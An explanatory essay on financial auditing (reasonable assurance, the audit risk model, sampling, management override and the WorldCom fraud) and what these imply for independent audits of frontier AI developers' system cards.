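# Reasonable Assurance and Management Override: What Financial Auditing Implies for AI Audits

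## What a financial audit is, and why AI audits are compared with it

In a financial audit, an independent accountant examines a company's accounts and gives a written opinion on whether they fairly represent its finances. Investors and lenders use this opinion when deciding whether to trust the company with money. The auditor offers them reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A material misstatement is an error, falsehood or omission large or important enough to affect their decisions.

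In recent years, officials and researchers who want outside checks on companies that build advanced AI have used the financial audit as one of their models. It appeals to them because financial auditors already do what an AI auditor would have to do, which is to read a company's confidential records and report a conclusion that people outside the company can rely on. Financial audits have also failed in well-known cases, including some in which a company's managers deceived the auditor.

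### The parties

A company's executives, known as management, prepare its accounts. These consist of a balance sheet (what the company owns and owes on a given date), statements of its income, cash flows and shareholders' equity, and explanatory notes. In the US, the management of a company whose shares trade on a public market must also certify the accounts and file them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Auditors Strengthen Capital Markets* (2021).

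The board of directors oversees management, and its audit committee oversees the auditor. Auditing standards often call these people "those charged with governance". The auditor is an outside accounting firm that does not prepare the accounts or vouch for the business. Under *AS 1000* (2024), a general standard from the PCAOB, which regulates audits of US listed companies, management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor is responsible for the opinion on them.

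Investors, banks and suppliers rely on the auditor's opinion. The SEC's *All About Auditors* (2002), a guide for the public, quotes the US Supreme Court as saying that the system's purpose is "to obviate the fear of loss from reliance on inaccurate information". Investors have reason to check an auditor's fees, because the company being audited pays them. The guide explains where to look up what a company has paid its auditor for the audit and for any consulting.

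The PCAOB addresses this conflict by imposing duties on auditors. The auditor's obligation to protect investors "transcends" its relationship with management and the audit committee. The auditor must also be independent in fact and in appearance, and it fails that test if a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would doubt its impartiality. These duties do not remove the incentive to keep a paying client happy, as the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed.

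### One balance, from ledger to opinion

Suppose a manufacturer reports $40 million of cash at the end of its financial year, all in one bank account. The figure comes from the ledger, the company's running record of its transactions. A bookkeeper enters each payment from a customer or to a supplier, and the balance on the last day of the year becomes the cash figure on the balance sheet.

Along the way, the figure passes through the company's internal controls, which are the approvals, checks and records used to prevent or catch misstatements. For example, one employee might record payments, a second approve them, and a third compare the ledger with the bank statement each month and investigate any difference. US law requires listed companies to maintain controls over their financial reporting and periodically assess how well they work. At some companies, the auditor gives a separate opinion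 on the controls.

The balance can still be wrong. If the bookkeeper accidentally enters a $4 million receipt twice, the accounts contain an error, which is an unintentional misstatement. If the finance director tells the bookkeeper to enter a $4 million receipt that never arrived, the misstatement is intentional, which makes it fraud. The ledger looks much the same in both cases. The monthly comparison with the bank statement should catch either one, but the finance director may have the authority to tell the employee who makes the comparison to ignore the difference. Auditors call this management override, and it is one reason fraud at the top of a company is harder to find than a clerk's mistake.

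The auditor has to judge whether a $4 million misstatement is material, and the dollar amount is only one factor. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), the auditor also considers how significant the item is to the company and how many other figures the misstatement affects. A much smaller shortfall in cash could be material if, for example, the company's lenders could demand repayment once its cash fell below an agreed minimum.

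When management reports "cash: $40 million" on a balance sheet, it makes several assertions. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* sorts such assertions into categories: that the money exists on the balance sheet date, that the company has the rights to it, that the accounts leave nothing out, that the amount is appropriate, and that the accounts describe it properly. One piece of evidence may not cover them all. For example, a bank can truthfully report a $40 million balance even though the company has pledged the money to a lender as security.

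The auditor now gathers audit evidence, which is all the information used to reach the audit's conclusions, including any that contradicts management. The easiest step is to ask the treasurer, but the PCAOB does not accept answers from company staff as sufficient by themselves. The auditor can also redo the monthly comparison or watch an employee do it, though the employee may work differently while being watched.

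A bank statement in the company's files came from outside, but the company has held it since. If it is an electronic copy, the auditor has to find out how the company received and stored it, and then test either the copy for changes or the controls meant to prevent them. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, so a competent forgery may go undetected.

These steps are based on a rough ranking of evidence by reliability. Other things being equal, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through somebody else, and an original is more reliable than a copy. Quantity does not make up for poor quality, since ten internal records that derive from the same false entry prove no more than one.

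By this ranking, the best evidence about cash comes from the bank. An external confirmation is a reply about a balance or contract that an outside party sends directly to the auditor. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the auditor should confirm cash held by third parties or obtain the evidence by directly accessing their records.

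To keep the company out of the exchange, the auditor selects the accounts, sends the request and receives the answer. Asking the bank to fill in the amount may give better evidence than asking it to agree to a figure, but fewer recipients reply. If the bank replies to the company by mistake, the auditor asks it to send the reply again, directly to the auditor. An unfamiliar return address or a missing signature may mean that someone has intercepted the exchange. If the auditor knows of a reason the bank might give a misleading answer, the auditor must consider it when choosing whom to ask.

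After the bank replies, the auditor weighs the reply with the evidence on the rest of the accounts and chooses one of four opinions. The PCAOB's AS 3101 covers the unqualified, or "clean", opinion, and AS 3105 covers the other three.

| Opinion | What the auditor states | How the $40 million might lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (unqualified) | The accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects | The bank confirms the balance, and the other evidence agrees |
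| Qualified | The accounts present them fairly "except for" a named matter | The bank reports $36 million, management will not correct the figure, and the rest of the accounts hold up |
| Adverse | The accounts do not present them fairly | The bank reports $2 million, and the invented cash has also inflated sales and profit |
| Disclaimer | The auditor expresses no opinion | Management forbids the auditor to contact the bank, and no other evidence fills the gap |

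The clean opinion is by far the most familiar to investors. The SEC says an auditor who cannot give one must either require the company to change its accounts or decline to issue the standard report. According to the university lecture *Ch12. Auditors’ Reports*, a material fault leads to a qualified opinion if it is confined to one part of the accounts, and to an adverse opinion if it runs through them.

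The last row of the table is an example of a scope limitation, a restriction that keeps the auditor from getting evidence needed for an opinion. Some limitations are nobody's fault, as when records no longer exist. A minor limitation may lead only to a qualified opinion, but when the client imposes a significant one, the PCAOB says the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

The rules on wording are strict as well. An auditor may not soften a qualification with "subject to", a phrase the PCAOB considers neither clear nor forceful enough. An auditor who disclaims an opinion should not list the procedures performed, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer. The auditor also may not disclaim an opinion on the financial statements as a whole and then approve selected items. These rules keep a company from benefiting when readers are reassured by completed tests that never addressed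 the point in doubt.

### Who writes the standards

Management prepares the accounts under accounting standards, and the auditor checks them under auditing standards. In the US, the accounting standards are generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which are written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit body, and recognised by the SEC. Auditing standards come from three main bodies.

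The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries use. *ISA 705 Revised* defines the same qualified, adverse and disclaimer opinions as the American rules.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which wrote the standards above, oversees audits of US listed companies. Congress created it through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron's bankruptcy. It is a non-profit corporation, and the SEC approves its rules, standards and budget. *Financial Assurance* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, describes the system as a possible model for AI. It explains that the PCAOB also registers audit firms, inspects their work, investigates them and imposes sanctions. *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) reported in October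 that the board had updated its standard-setting agenda after its first public comment period. In November the board set up five new enforcement units, one of them named "super intelligence", according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026).

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for most other US audits, including those of private companies. In May 2026, its Auditing Standards Board approved a requirement that auditors seek external confirmation of cash held by third parties, unless certain conditions exist (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA’s Auditing Board Updates Confirmation Standards*).

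### The comparison with AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build models at or near the most capable level, also publish claims about themselves. When they release a new model, they often publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it put in place. The NTIA called financial assurance "an obvious referent for AI assurance", and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) developed the comparison further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent experts, with secure access to confidential information, to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to evaluate their practices against relevant standards. In their analogy, the system card corresponds to the financial statements. The developer's safety and security measures, and its means of tracing the computing power it uses, correspond to internal controls,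 whose effectiveness the auditor should assess. A sentence in a system card reporting that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks would then resemble the manufacturer's line for cash. Employees run the tests, record the results and summarise them for publication, and they could make a mistake or lie at any of those steps.

The analogy is weakest where the manufacturer's auditor writes to the bank, which keeps its own record of the $40 million. For the claim about cyberattacks, the developer ran the tests, keeps the logs and holds the model, and there may be no independent records. Outsiders can run their own tests, but Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, and that anything deeper was at the developer's discretion. The most ambitious AI audit would make the financial auditor's promise of reasonable assurance that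 the system card is free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A much more modest audit would certify only that the card agrees with whatever records the developer chose to show. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit gives. The auditor would be able to rule out material deception by the developer only at the highest level, which they did not think was yet feasible.

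## What reasonable assurance promises

Auditors obtain reasonable assurance by reducing audit risk to what the PCAOB, in *AS 1000*, calls "an appropriately low level". Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on materially misstated accounts. *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), sets almost the same requirement.

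The promise covers only material misstatements, those that could affect readers' decisions. If the manufacturer from the previous section books a $4,000 repair bill in the wrong year, the auditor has no duty to find the mistake. The auditor can give a clean opinion even when the statements contain many such mistakes, including some the auditor knows about. But small misstatements can add up, so the auditor has to consider them together as well as one by one. The auditor also doesn't promise that the company is well run or will survive.

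Audit risk does not include the risk that an auditor reports that sound accounts are materially misstated. IFAC considers that risk ordinarily insignificant. When auditors wrongly suspect a misstatement, they will usually do more work and discover that the figure was right. They have no reason to recheck a figure they have wrongly accepted.

### Limited assurance and guarantees

Accountants also sell a weaker product called limited assurance. The IAASB's *Glossary* (2009) defines the two levels by the remaining risk of a wrong conclusion, which is higher for limited assurance but still acceptable in the circumstances. The accountant does less work and words the conclusion differently. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives sample wording in which an accountant giving reasonable assurance states an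 opinion that management's claim is reasonably stated, while one giving limited assurance reports only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement.

Readers can easily take the negative wording to promise more than it does. An accountant who had barely looked could truthfully report that nothing came to their attention, so how much the statement assures depends on how much work the accountant did. Accountants use this wording for reviews of listed companies' half-year accounts, and usually for sustainability reports, which cover matters such as emissions and water use.

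Reasonable assurance is also weaker than a guarantee, because an auditor can follow the standards and still approve accounts that contain a material misstatement. Under ISA 200, the later discovery of such a misstatement "does not by itself indicate" that the auditor broke the standards. That depends on the procedures the auditor performed, the evidence they produced, and whether the opinion followed from that evidence.

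### Why auditors cannot be certain

Some of the uncertainty is in the accounts themselves. The manufacturer has to estimate how many of its customers will never pay, and competent accountants could reasonably choose different figures. IFAC points out that extra audit work cannot remove this variation. The auditor can ask whether the estimate is reasonable and whether management's estimates all lean in the same direction, but has no true figure to check the estimate against until the customers pay or default.

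The auditor's powers are limited too. Managers may withhold records, deliberately or not, so the auditor cannot be sure of having seen everything. The auditor has no power of search, because an audit is not an official investigation. ISA 200 lets the auditor accept documents as genuine unless there is a reason to doubt them, and people who collude to falsify documents try to avoid giving the auditor such a reason.

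Time and money also impose limits. Investors want an opinion at a reasonable price, while the accounts are still useful. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost of examining all the data against the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. But IFAC does not accept difficulty, time or cost as a sufficient reason to skip a procedure that has no alternative.

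ICAEW's *Limited vs reasonable assurance* says that 100% testing is never possible. Even if software made it possible, auditors could not be certain of their conclusions. The PCAOB notes that an auditor could apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement, because the procedure was the wrong one or the auditor failed to recognise what a document showed. Most audit evidence is therefore persuasive rather than conclusive. *Selected Issues in Relation to Financial Statement Audits* (2007), from the European accountants' federation FEE, explains that this is why auditors express an opinion rather than certify a fact.

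### The audit risk model

Auditors plan their work around a simple formula, which combines the three risks defined in PCAOB's *AS 1101*:

AR = IR × CR × DR

- **AR** is audit risk, the risk that remains at the end.
- **IR** is inherent risk, the chance that a figure would be materially wrong if the company had no controls over it.
- **CR** is control risk, the chance that the company's internal controls would fail to prevent or catch such a misstatement.
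- **DR** is detection risk, the chance that the auditor's own procedures would then miss it.

Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. The auditor can lower detection risk by doing more or better work, or by doing it closer to the end of the year.

Suppose the auditor is examining the manufacturer's sales and will accept an audit risk of 5%. Managers' bonuses depend on sales, and some of the contracts are complicated, so the auditor sets inherent risk at 80%. Tests of the company's controls suggest that they would stop about half of all material misstatements, so control risk is 50%. The chance that a material misstatement reaches the auditor is then 80% × 50%, or 40%. To keep audit risk to 5%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 5% ÷ 40%, or 12.5%, which means the audit procedures may miss one such misstatement in eight.

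Now suppose the tests show that employees routinely ignore the controls. Control risk rises to 100%, and the auditor has to plan for a misstatement reaching the audit 80% of the time. Detection risk must fall to 5% ÷ 80%, or 6.25%, so the procedures may miss only one in sixteen of those misstatements. The auditor needs much stronger evidence to give the same opinion.

A longer version of the formula in AS 2315 splits detection risk in two. One part is the risk that broad comparisons, such as checking reported sales against the volume of goods shipped, miss a misstatement. The other is the risk that detailed tests of individual items miss it. If the auditor can accept a detection risk of 12.5% and thinks the comparisons would miss half of all material misstatements, the detailed tests can miss up to 25% of the ones the comparisons miss. Without useful comparisons, the detailed tests can miss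 only 12.5% of all material misstatements.

The formula is less exact than it looks. The PCAOB presents it as a planning aid that some auditors find useful, and does not claim it includes every relevant factor. The inputs are judgements, and no one can observe whether a company's inherent risk was really 80%.

There is also a problem with what the answer means. It is tempting to read an audit risk of 5% as a 5% chance that a given clean opinion is wrong. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, showed that this is a mistake. Take the example above, and suppose that neither the company's controls nor the auditor has found a material misstatement. There may never have been one, which had a 20% chance at the outset. Or there was one and everybody missed it, which had a 5% chance. Those are the only two possibilities left, and the bad one accounts for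 5 parts in 25. Leslie's formula gives the same result:

AR ÷ (AR + 1 − IR) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%

The difference is small when inherent risk is low. In one of Leslie's examples, with inherent risk at 25%, the simple formula gives 0.75% and the corrected one 0.99%. The difference becomes very large when misstatement was likely from the start. At an inherent risk of 100%, the corrected figure is 100% however much work the auditor has done, because failing to find a misstatement should not reassure an auditor who knows that one exists.

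The simple formula also multiplies the risks as if they were independent, but they are not independent if the same executive switches off a control and fabricates the evidence the auditor will see.

### Fifty-nine clean items

Much of the auditor's evidence comes from samples. Suppose the manufacturer made many thousands of payments during the year, and a second employee was supposed to approve each one. The auditor picks 59 payments at random and finds a proper approval for every one.

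If 5% of all payments lacked approval, each payment picked would have a 95% chance of having approval. The chance that all 59 had it would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. Since that result would be unlikely, the auditor can conclude with about 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%.

Large firms use samples of about this size. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts at six large accounting firms. The inputs they reported imply samples of 22 to 59 items for testing controls. The sample of 22 comes from accepting 90% confidence and a failure rate of up to 10%. The PCAOB's illustration uses 60 items and the same 5% limit. The PCAOB says an auditor who finds two or more failures among the 60 may conclude that the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is unacceptable.

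A clean sample says much less about rare problems:

| True share of bad items | Chance that 59 random items are all clean |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 94% |

If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, the sample will almost always miss it. Auditors partly make up for this by examining large items individually. All six firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues require or encourage staff to examine every item larger than the misstatement they could tolerate in the account. A very large false invoice should therefore be examined, while sampling covers the smaller items.

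When a sample contains misstatements, the auditor has to scale them up to the full set of items. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor tests 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is one twentieth of the total, so the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000. One expert in the survey said that audit teams sometimes skip this step because the error in the sample looks small.

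This arithmetic assumes that the population is complete and the items are authentic. If the company leaves a payment out of the list, the auditor cannot select it. Similarly, the PCAOB notes that writing to customers about the debts in the company's records will not reveal debts that the company never recorded. An auditor can look for sales missing from the ledger by starting from shipping documents, but this works only if those documents are complete.

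Authenticity matters just as much. If somebody has forged a convincing approval for every unauthorised payment, all 59 items will look clean whatever the true failure rate is. The 4.8% then becomes 100%, and a larger sample would not help. The PCAOB classes failures unrelated to sample size as "nonsampling risk" and considers that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That is plausible for an auditor's carelessness, but less so for forgery, where somebody is trying to deceive a careful auditor.

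### No official percentage

No law or professional standard sets the 5% used in these examples. The PCAOB asks for an "appropriately low" audit risk and IFAC for an "acceptably low" one, and neither gives a number. Auditors may express their assessments in percentages or in words such as "low" and "high". The PCAOB's table of worked examples uses an audit risk of 5%, but only "for illustrative purposes". Leslie complained in 1984 that the 5% in an earlier version of that table seemed to have become a standard anyway.

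The firms' policies contain no common number either. For most tests of controls, the experts surveyed by Christensen and colleagues reported confidence levels of 90% to 95%, although one firm went as low as 60%. For detailed tests of account balances, the levels ranged from 30% to 96%. The firm that reported 30% would use it when inherent and control risk were low and the broad comparisons worked well. Auditors combine each test with other evidence, so none of these percentages measures the assurance that the whole audit provides.

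Auditors may not all have the same level of assurance in mind. In *Auditors' perceptions of reasonable assurance in audit work*, Law (2008) found that partners had higher perceptions of reasonable assurance than staff auditors. Partners sign off on the opinion, while junior colleagues do much of the testing, so this difference could affect how much evidence each thinks is enough.

Courts face a similar problem in putting numbers on their standards of proof. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* reports a survey in which US trial judges assigned percentages to six legal standards. Their answers for "beyond a reasonable doubt" closely matched those of judges surveyed roughly fifty years ago. These percentages describe proof in court, so they can't be used to quantify reasonable assurance in an audit.

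In CFA Institute's *Independent Auditor's Report Survey Results* (2010), a survey by an association of investment professionals, 66% of respondents wanted the auditor's report to state the level of assurance the auditor had actually achieved, and 77% wanted information about materiality. The second request is much easier to meet, because auditors already set a materiality figure in dollars when they plan the audit. To meet the first honestly, they would have to put numbers on judgements that the standards let them express in words.

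### How fraud entered the promise

Auditors did not always accept that their promise covered fraud. In 1938 it emerged that the US drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported roughly $19 million of inventory and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditor had not inspected the inventory or written to the customers, and the profession's rules did not then require either step. The following year the profession made both standard practice. Auditors now had to look beyond the company's books, but they still resisted the idea that finding fraud was a purpose of the audit.

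The AICPA's Statements on Auditing Standards (SAS) governed US audits before the PCAOB existed. SAS 16, issued in 1977, required auditors to plan a search for material errors and "irregularities", the profession's word for intentional misstatements. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, which the AICPA had set up to study auditors' responsibilities, went further and concluded that auditors should design an audit to provide reasonable assurance that material fraud had not affected the accounts.

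The AICPA adopted this approach ten years later in SAS 53, which required auditors to design the audit to provide reasonable assurance of detecting material errors and irregularities. SAS 82, from 1997, finally used the word "fraud" and required auditors to specifically assess the risk of it. SAS 99 replaced SAS 82 in 2002 and added tests aimed at management override.

Readers of the audit report did not see all of this change. In 1988, the AICPA also replaced the standard two-paragraph report, which had not mentioned reasonable assurance or materiality. The draft of the new report referred to intentional misstatement, but the final version did not. Gist, Shastri and colleagues (2005), in *On The Effectiveness Of The Auditing Standards Board In Improving Audit Communication*, tested the possible effects of that omission. They showed the old report, the new report, and a version that explicitly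 mentioned fraud to two groups: audit partners and managers, and investment and banking professionals. Both groups found the new report easier to understand than the old one. The auditors saw much more risk to auditors in the version that mentioned fraud than the financial professionals did.

Gist and colleagues suggest that this difference might explain why the profession kept any mention of fraud out of the report while accepting responsibility for it in the standards. The required report for listed US companies has included the phrase "whether due to error or fraud" only since 2017.

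### The expectations gap

The expectations gap is the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor undertakes to do. Part of the gap arises because some readers do not understand the auditor's report. Gist and colleagues cite a 1977 survey in which only a third of individual shareholders, and fewer than half of bankers and financial analysts, said they understood the report completely. In a 1978 survey of shareholders, 21.5% found it difficult to understand. Both surveys concerned the old two-paragraph report, so they are weak evidence of how investors read the current one.

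More recent evidence is mixed. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) showed the same disclosure about a company's water management to experienced auditors and to MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. They told some participants that the disclosure had received reasonable assurance and others that it had received limited assurance, then asked them all to rate their confidence that the company had stated the information fairly.

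The students trusted the disclosure less when it had only limited assurance, but they did not lower their confidence as much as the auditors did, which left a significant gap between the groups. With reasonable assurance, the gap disappeared. This result favors reasonable assurance, but it comes from a voluntary sustainability report, not an audit of a company's accounts, and the students had no fraud to consider. KPMG, which sells assurance at both levels, gave the researchers a grant. Bhaskar and colleagues also note that earlier research tended to find that investors had more confidence in audited information than auditors thought it deserved.

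Critics of the profession say that "reasonable assurance" lets auditors sell confidence in good years and explain its limits after a fraud. Courts consider the phrase when deciding whether an auditor was negligent, according to Compliance Week. *The Impact of Proposed Changes to the Content of the Audit Report*, an experiment on jurors' judgements of negligence, found that clarifying the term within the report reduced auditors' exposure to litigation. The critics can also point to the rule that a missed fraud does not by itself prove a bad audit. Investors cannot tell from their losses whether the auditor provided the assurance promised, and the evidence that would settle the question is in the auditor's own files.

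*The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the SEC, warns auditors against concentrating on the risk of error and overlooking the risk of fraud, and reports recent shortcomings in how they carry out their fraud detection responsibilities. An auditor who thinks of fraud mainly as an exception to what reasonable assurance promises may be less likely to look for it.

The profession replies that the limits are real and that investors are better off knowing them. When the PCAOB proposed *AS 1000*, it planned to drop several older passages about what an audit cannot do, including a statement that the auditor "is not an insurer" and that the report is not a guarantee. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the auditors of US listed companies, asked the board to keep that statement. It argued that investors can expect "good faith and integrity, but not infallibility",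 and that knowing this may help them decide where to invest. Other commenters, mostly audit firms, warned that removing the passages would widen the expectations gap.

I find both sides' claims compatible, 

since the same sentence can inform an investor and protect an auditor. A competent auditor can miss a well-made forgery, and a rule that made auditors pay for every such miss would turn them into insurers. But the people who most wanted the warning kept were the people it shields.

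The PCAOB added the words "not absolute assurance" to the final standard but left out the longer list of limitations, including the line about insurers. Its accompanying release, *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024), states that the meaning of reasonable assurance had not changed and that the difficulty of detecting fraud does not diminish the auditor's duty to plan for it.

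The PCAOB also declined to require auditors to start from a more suspicious view of management. An investor group had pointed to a 2000 proposal that auditors presume, for part of their work, that managers at various levels might be dishonest, including by colluding, overriding controls and falsifying documents. The board answered that presuming dishonesty would have implications beyond the standard it was writing. Under *AS 1000*, auditors must assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest.

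## How managers override controls, and the tests every audit must run

An employee at the manufacturer who wants to hide a false payment has to deceive the colleagues who approve and check payments, or persuade them to help. Management override takes less effort because the finance director can tell them to approve it, and the controls may still appear to work.

The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), or ISA 240, requires auditors to accept that they are more likely to miss fraud than error, and more likely to miss fraud by managers than by employees. The IAASB does not let auditors use the limits of an audit to justify settling for unpersuasive evidence.

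In the US, the PCAOB adopted SAS 99 and later renumbered it AS 2401. According to the version in force until the end of 2016, *Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit*, managers can order employees to take part in a fraud or ask for their help, and can override controls in unpredictable ways. The head of a subsidiary can do the same and distort the whole group's accounts.

In a small company, an owner who approves every payment may make up for missing controls and leave employees little chance to steal. But the same authority lets the owner override controls, and nobody is in a position to prevent it.

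### The main methods

The simplest method is a false journal entry. A journal entry records a change in the ledger, with matching amounts in at least two accounts. Most entries come from ordinary business, such as a sale or a wage payment, but accountants also make some by hand when they close the books. The finance director can have somebody add $4 million to both sales and the debts customers owe, even though no sale took place.

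Managers can bias an estimate without inventing a transaction. Suppose customers owe the manufacturer $100 million and the finance director expects 5% of it to go unpaid. If the director puts 2% in the accounts instead, profit rises by $3 million, and nobody can show at the time that the figure is a lie.

Managers can also arrange a real transaction for a false purpose, such as a sale the buyer has secretly agreed to reverse. They can leave a debt out of the accounts or move a December expense into January. The IAASB points out that automated controls reduce accidental errors, but managers can still change the amounts a system posts and may leave little visible trace.

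To support any of this, managers may need to forge documents, such as by altering shipping records or faking the electronic approval on a payment. ISA 240 does not require auditors to run tests designed to find forgeries, but they must investigate if something makes them doubt a document, such as a duplicated serial number, an unfamiliar logo, or a file last edited after its supposed completion date.

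Collusion is harder to deal with because auditors check one person's answer against another's. Several employees may give the same false explanation or present false evidence that a control worked. An outside company may send the auditor a false confirmation. The PCAOB accepted that such evidence can persuade even an auditor who has done the work properly.

These frauds can start without a grand plan. Managers may persuade themselves that they are only interpreting the accounting rules aggressively, or that better results next quarter will let them correct the figures.

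### How WorldCom turned bills into assets

Staff at WorldCom, a US telecommunications company, used ordinary bookkeeping to carry out one of the largest frauds ever at a public company. In *Report of Investigation*, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries from 1999 to 2002. They were new members of WorldCom's board, which had asked them to investigate. They could not interview the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, or anyone from the auditor, Arthur Andersen, so their account of who knew what is incomplete.

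WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other companies to carry calls and data over their networks. Analysts watched these costs as a share of revenue. In 2001 WorldCom reported a steady 42%, but the true figure was typically above 50%.

At first, managers closed the gap by releasing accruals. When a company expects a bill, it records the expense and sets aside an amount, called an accrual, to cover it. If the bill turns out smaller, the company can release the excess, which lowers its reported expenses for the period in which it does so. WorldCom improperly released about $3.3 billion of accruals in 1999 and 2000. In some cases nobody had checked whether there was an excess. In others, managers had kept a real excess until they needed a better quarter, or had used money set aside for something else.

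By the end of 2000, they had nearly run out of accruals to release. Sullivan then had staff record much of WorldCom's line costs, the fees it paid to use other companies' networks, as assets. A company that buys a $12 million cable that will last twelve years records an asset and charges about $1 million a year against profit, but if it pays $12 million to use somebody else's cable this year, it has to charge the whole amount now. The SEC alleged that managers chose how much to reclassify to keep earnings in line with analysts' forecasts.

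On 17 April 2001, after the quarter had ended, operating managers concluded that they could not cut line costs enough. By 20 April, a director in the accounting department had given a manager there a one-page schedule of amounts and account numbers for the first transfer. The manager took $771 million off line costs and added $629 million to a long-term asset account and $142 million to "construction in progress", the account for unfinished projects. The entry did not worry her, because she often booked entries of $500 million to $1 billion without detailed support.

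Over the next few days she moved another $402 million into construction in progress, bringing the total there to $544 million. Staff covered the remaining $227 million by releasing an accrual for ocean cables. On 26 April, WorldCom reported line costs of 42% of revenue instead of 50%.

Staff made similar transfers in each of the next four quarters:

| Quarter | Line costs moved to assets | Reported pre-tax result | Result without the transfer |
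|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2001 | $544 million | Profit | Smaller profit |
| Second, 2001 | $560 million | $159 million profit | $401 million loss |
| Third, 2001 | $743 million | Profit | Smaller profit |
| Fourth, 2001 | $841 million | $401 million profit | $440 million loss |
| First, 2002 | $818 million | $240 million profit | $578 million loss |

The last column removes only these transfers and leaves WorldCom's other false entries in place.

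The scheme needed many people's cooperation. The false amounts lacked the spending authorisation that real capital projects had, so the group that tracked the company's assets had to add them to its records by hand. The group that reported capital spending kept two versions of its report and widely circulated only the one without the false amounts. For the third quarter, the controller, David Myers, told the head of that group on a Post-it note to assume $742 million.

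By the second quarter, employees were sharing their doubts. One manager concluded that the accounting was wrong and began looking for another job. By the fourth quarter, some employees were refusing to take part, but nobody took effective action to stop or expose the fraud. Many feared for their jobs, and others assumed that Sullivan, who was highly regarded in the industry, had found a legitimate loophole. The SEC later accused the director of property accounting of taking part in the fraud.

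Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen knew about the transfers. WorldCom's staff repeatedly refused Andersen access to the computerised general ledger, struck items from its requests for information and gave it altered reports. In a statement quoted in CRN's *SEC Files Fraud Charges Against Worldcom*, Andersen said that Sullivan had withheld important information about line costs.

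That explains only part of the failure. Andersen did not tell the board's audit committee that WorldCom was obstructing it. It privately rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client, yet judged the risk of fraud to be moderate at most and relied on the company's controls without testing them adequately. It also found the company's steady figures reassuring, though the industry was volatile and the purpose of the fraud was to keep line costs steady.

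WorldCom's internal auditors, employees who examine the company's own operations, discovered the transfers even though they reported in most respects to Sullivan and generally did not examine financial reporting until 2002. When they began reviewing line costs in July 2001, Myers told the employee in charge of system security to keep them out of the accounts that showed head-office adjustments.

In the spring of 2002, soon after Ebbers resigned, WorldCom's internal auditors reviewed capital spending and persisted when Sullivan and Myers discouraged them. They found the transfers through the general ledger, which Andersen had asked to see. Myers eventually admitted to them that he could not support the entries. The audit committee took the matter seriously, and WorldCom's new outside auditors agreed that the accounting was improper. The board dismissed Sullivan.

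WorldCom announced on 25 June 2002 that it would correct $3.852 billion of transfers, and it filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. The SEC alleged that the company had overstated its income by about $3.055 billion in 2001 and $797 million in the first quarter of 2002. Beresford and colleagues put the improper reductions in line costs over those five quarters at $3.8 billion, including $3.5 billion of costs moved to assets.

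### How much a clean file proves

When an auditor's tests find nothing suspicious, that is reassuring only if they would probably have found something at a fraudulent company. The following example shows how much this matters, using illustrative numbers that do not estimate how common fraud is.

Suppose managers are committing a material fraud at 3% of companies, and an honest company yields a clean file 95% of the time. Of 10,000 companies, 300 are fraudulent and 9,700 are honest. The honest companies yield 9,215 clean files. The other 485 honest companies have lost a contract or made an innocent mistake that looks bad.

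How many fraudulent companies also yield a clean file depends on whether their managers can fabricate the evidence:

| | Managers cannot fabricate the evidence | Managers can fabricate the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fraudulent company yields a clean file | 10% | 90% |
| Clean files from fraudulent companies | 30 | 270 |
| Clean files from honest companies | 9,215 | 9,215 |
| Chance that a company with a clean file is fraudulent | 0.3% | 2.8% |

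The last figure in the right-hand column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

(0.03 × 0.90) ÷ (0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.95) = 2.8%

If managers cannot fabricate the evidence, a clean audit file lowers the probability of fraud from 3% to about 0.3%. If they can, the probability hardly changes, even though the auditor has done the same work and the file looks the same.

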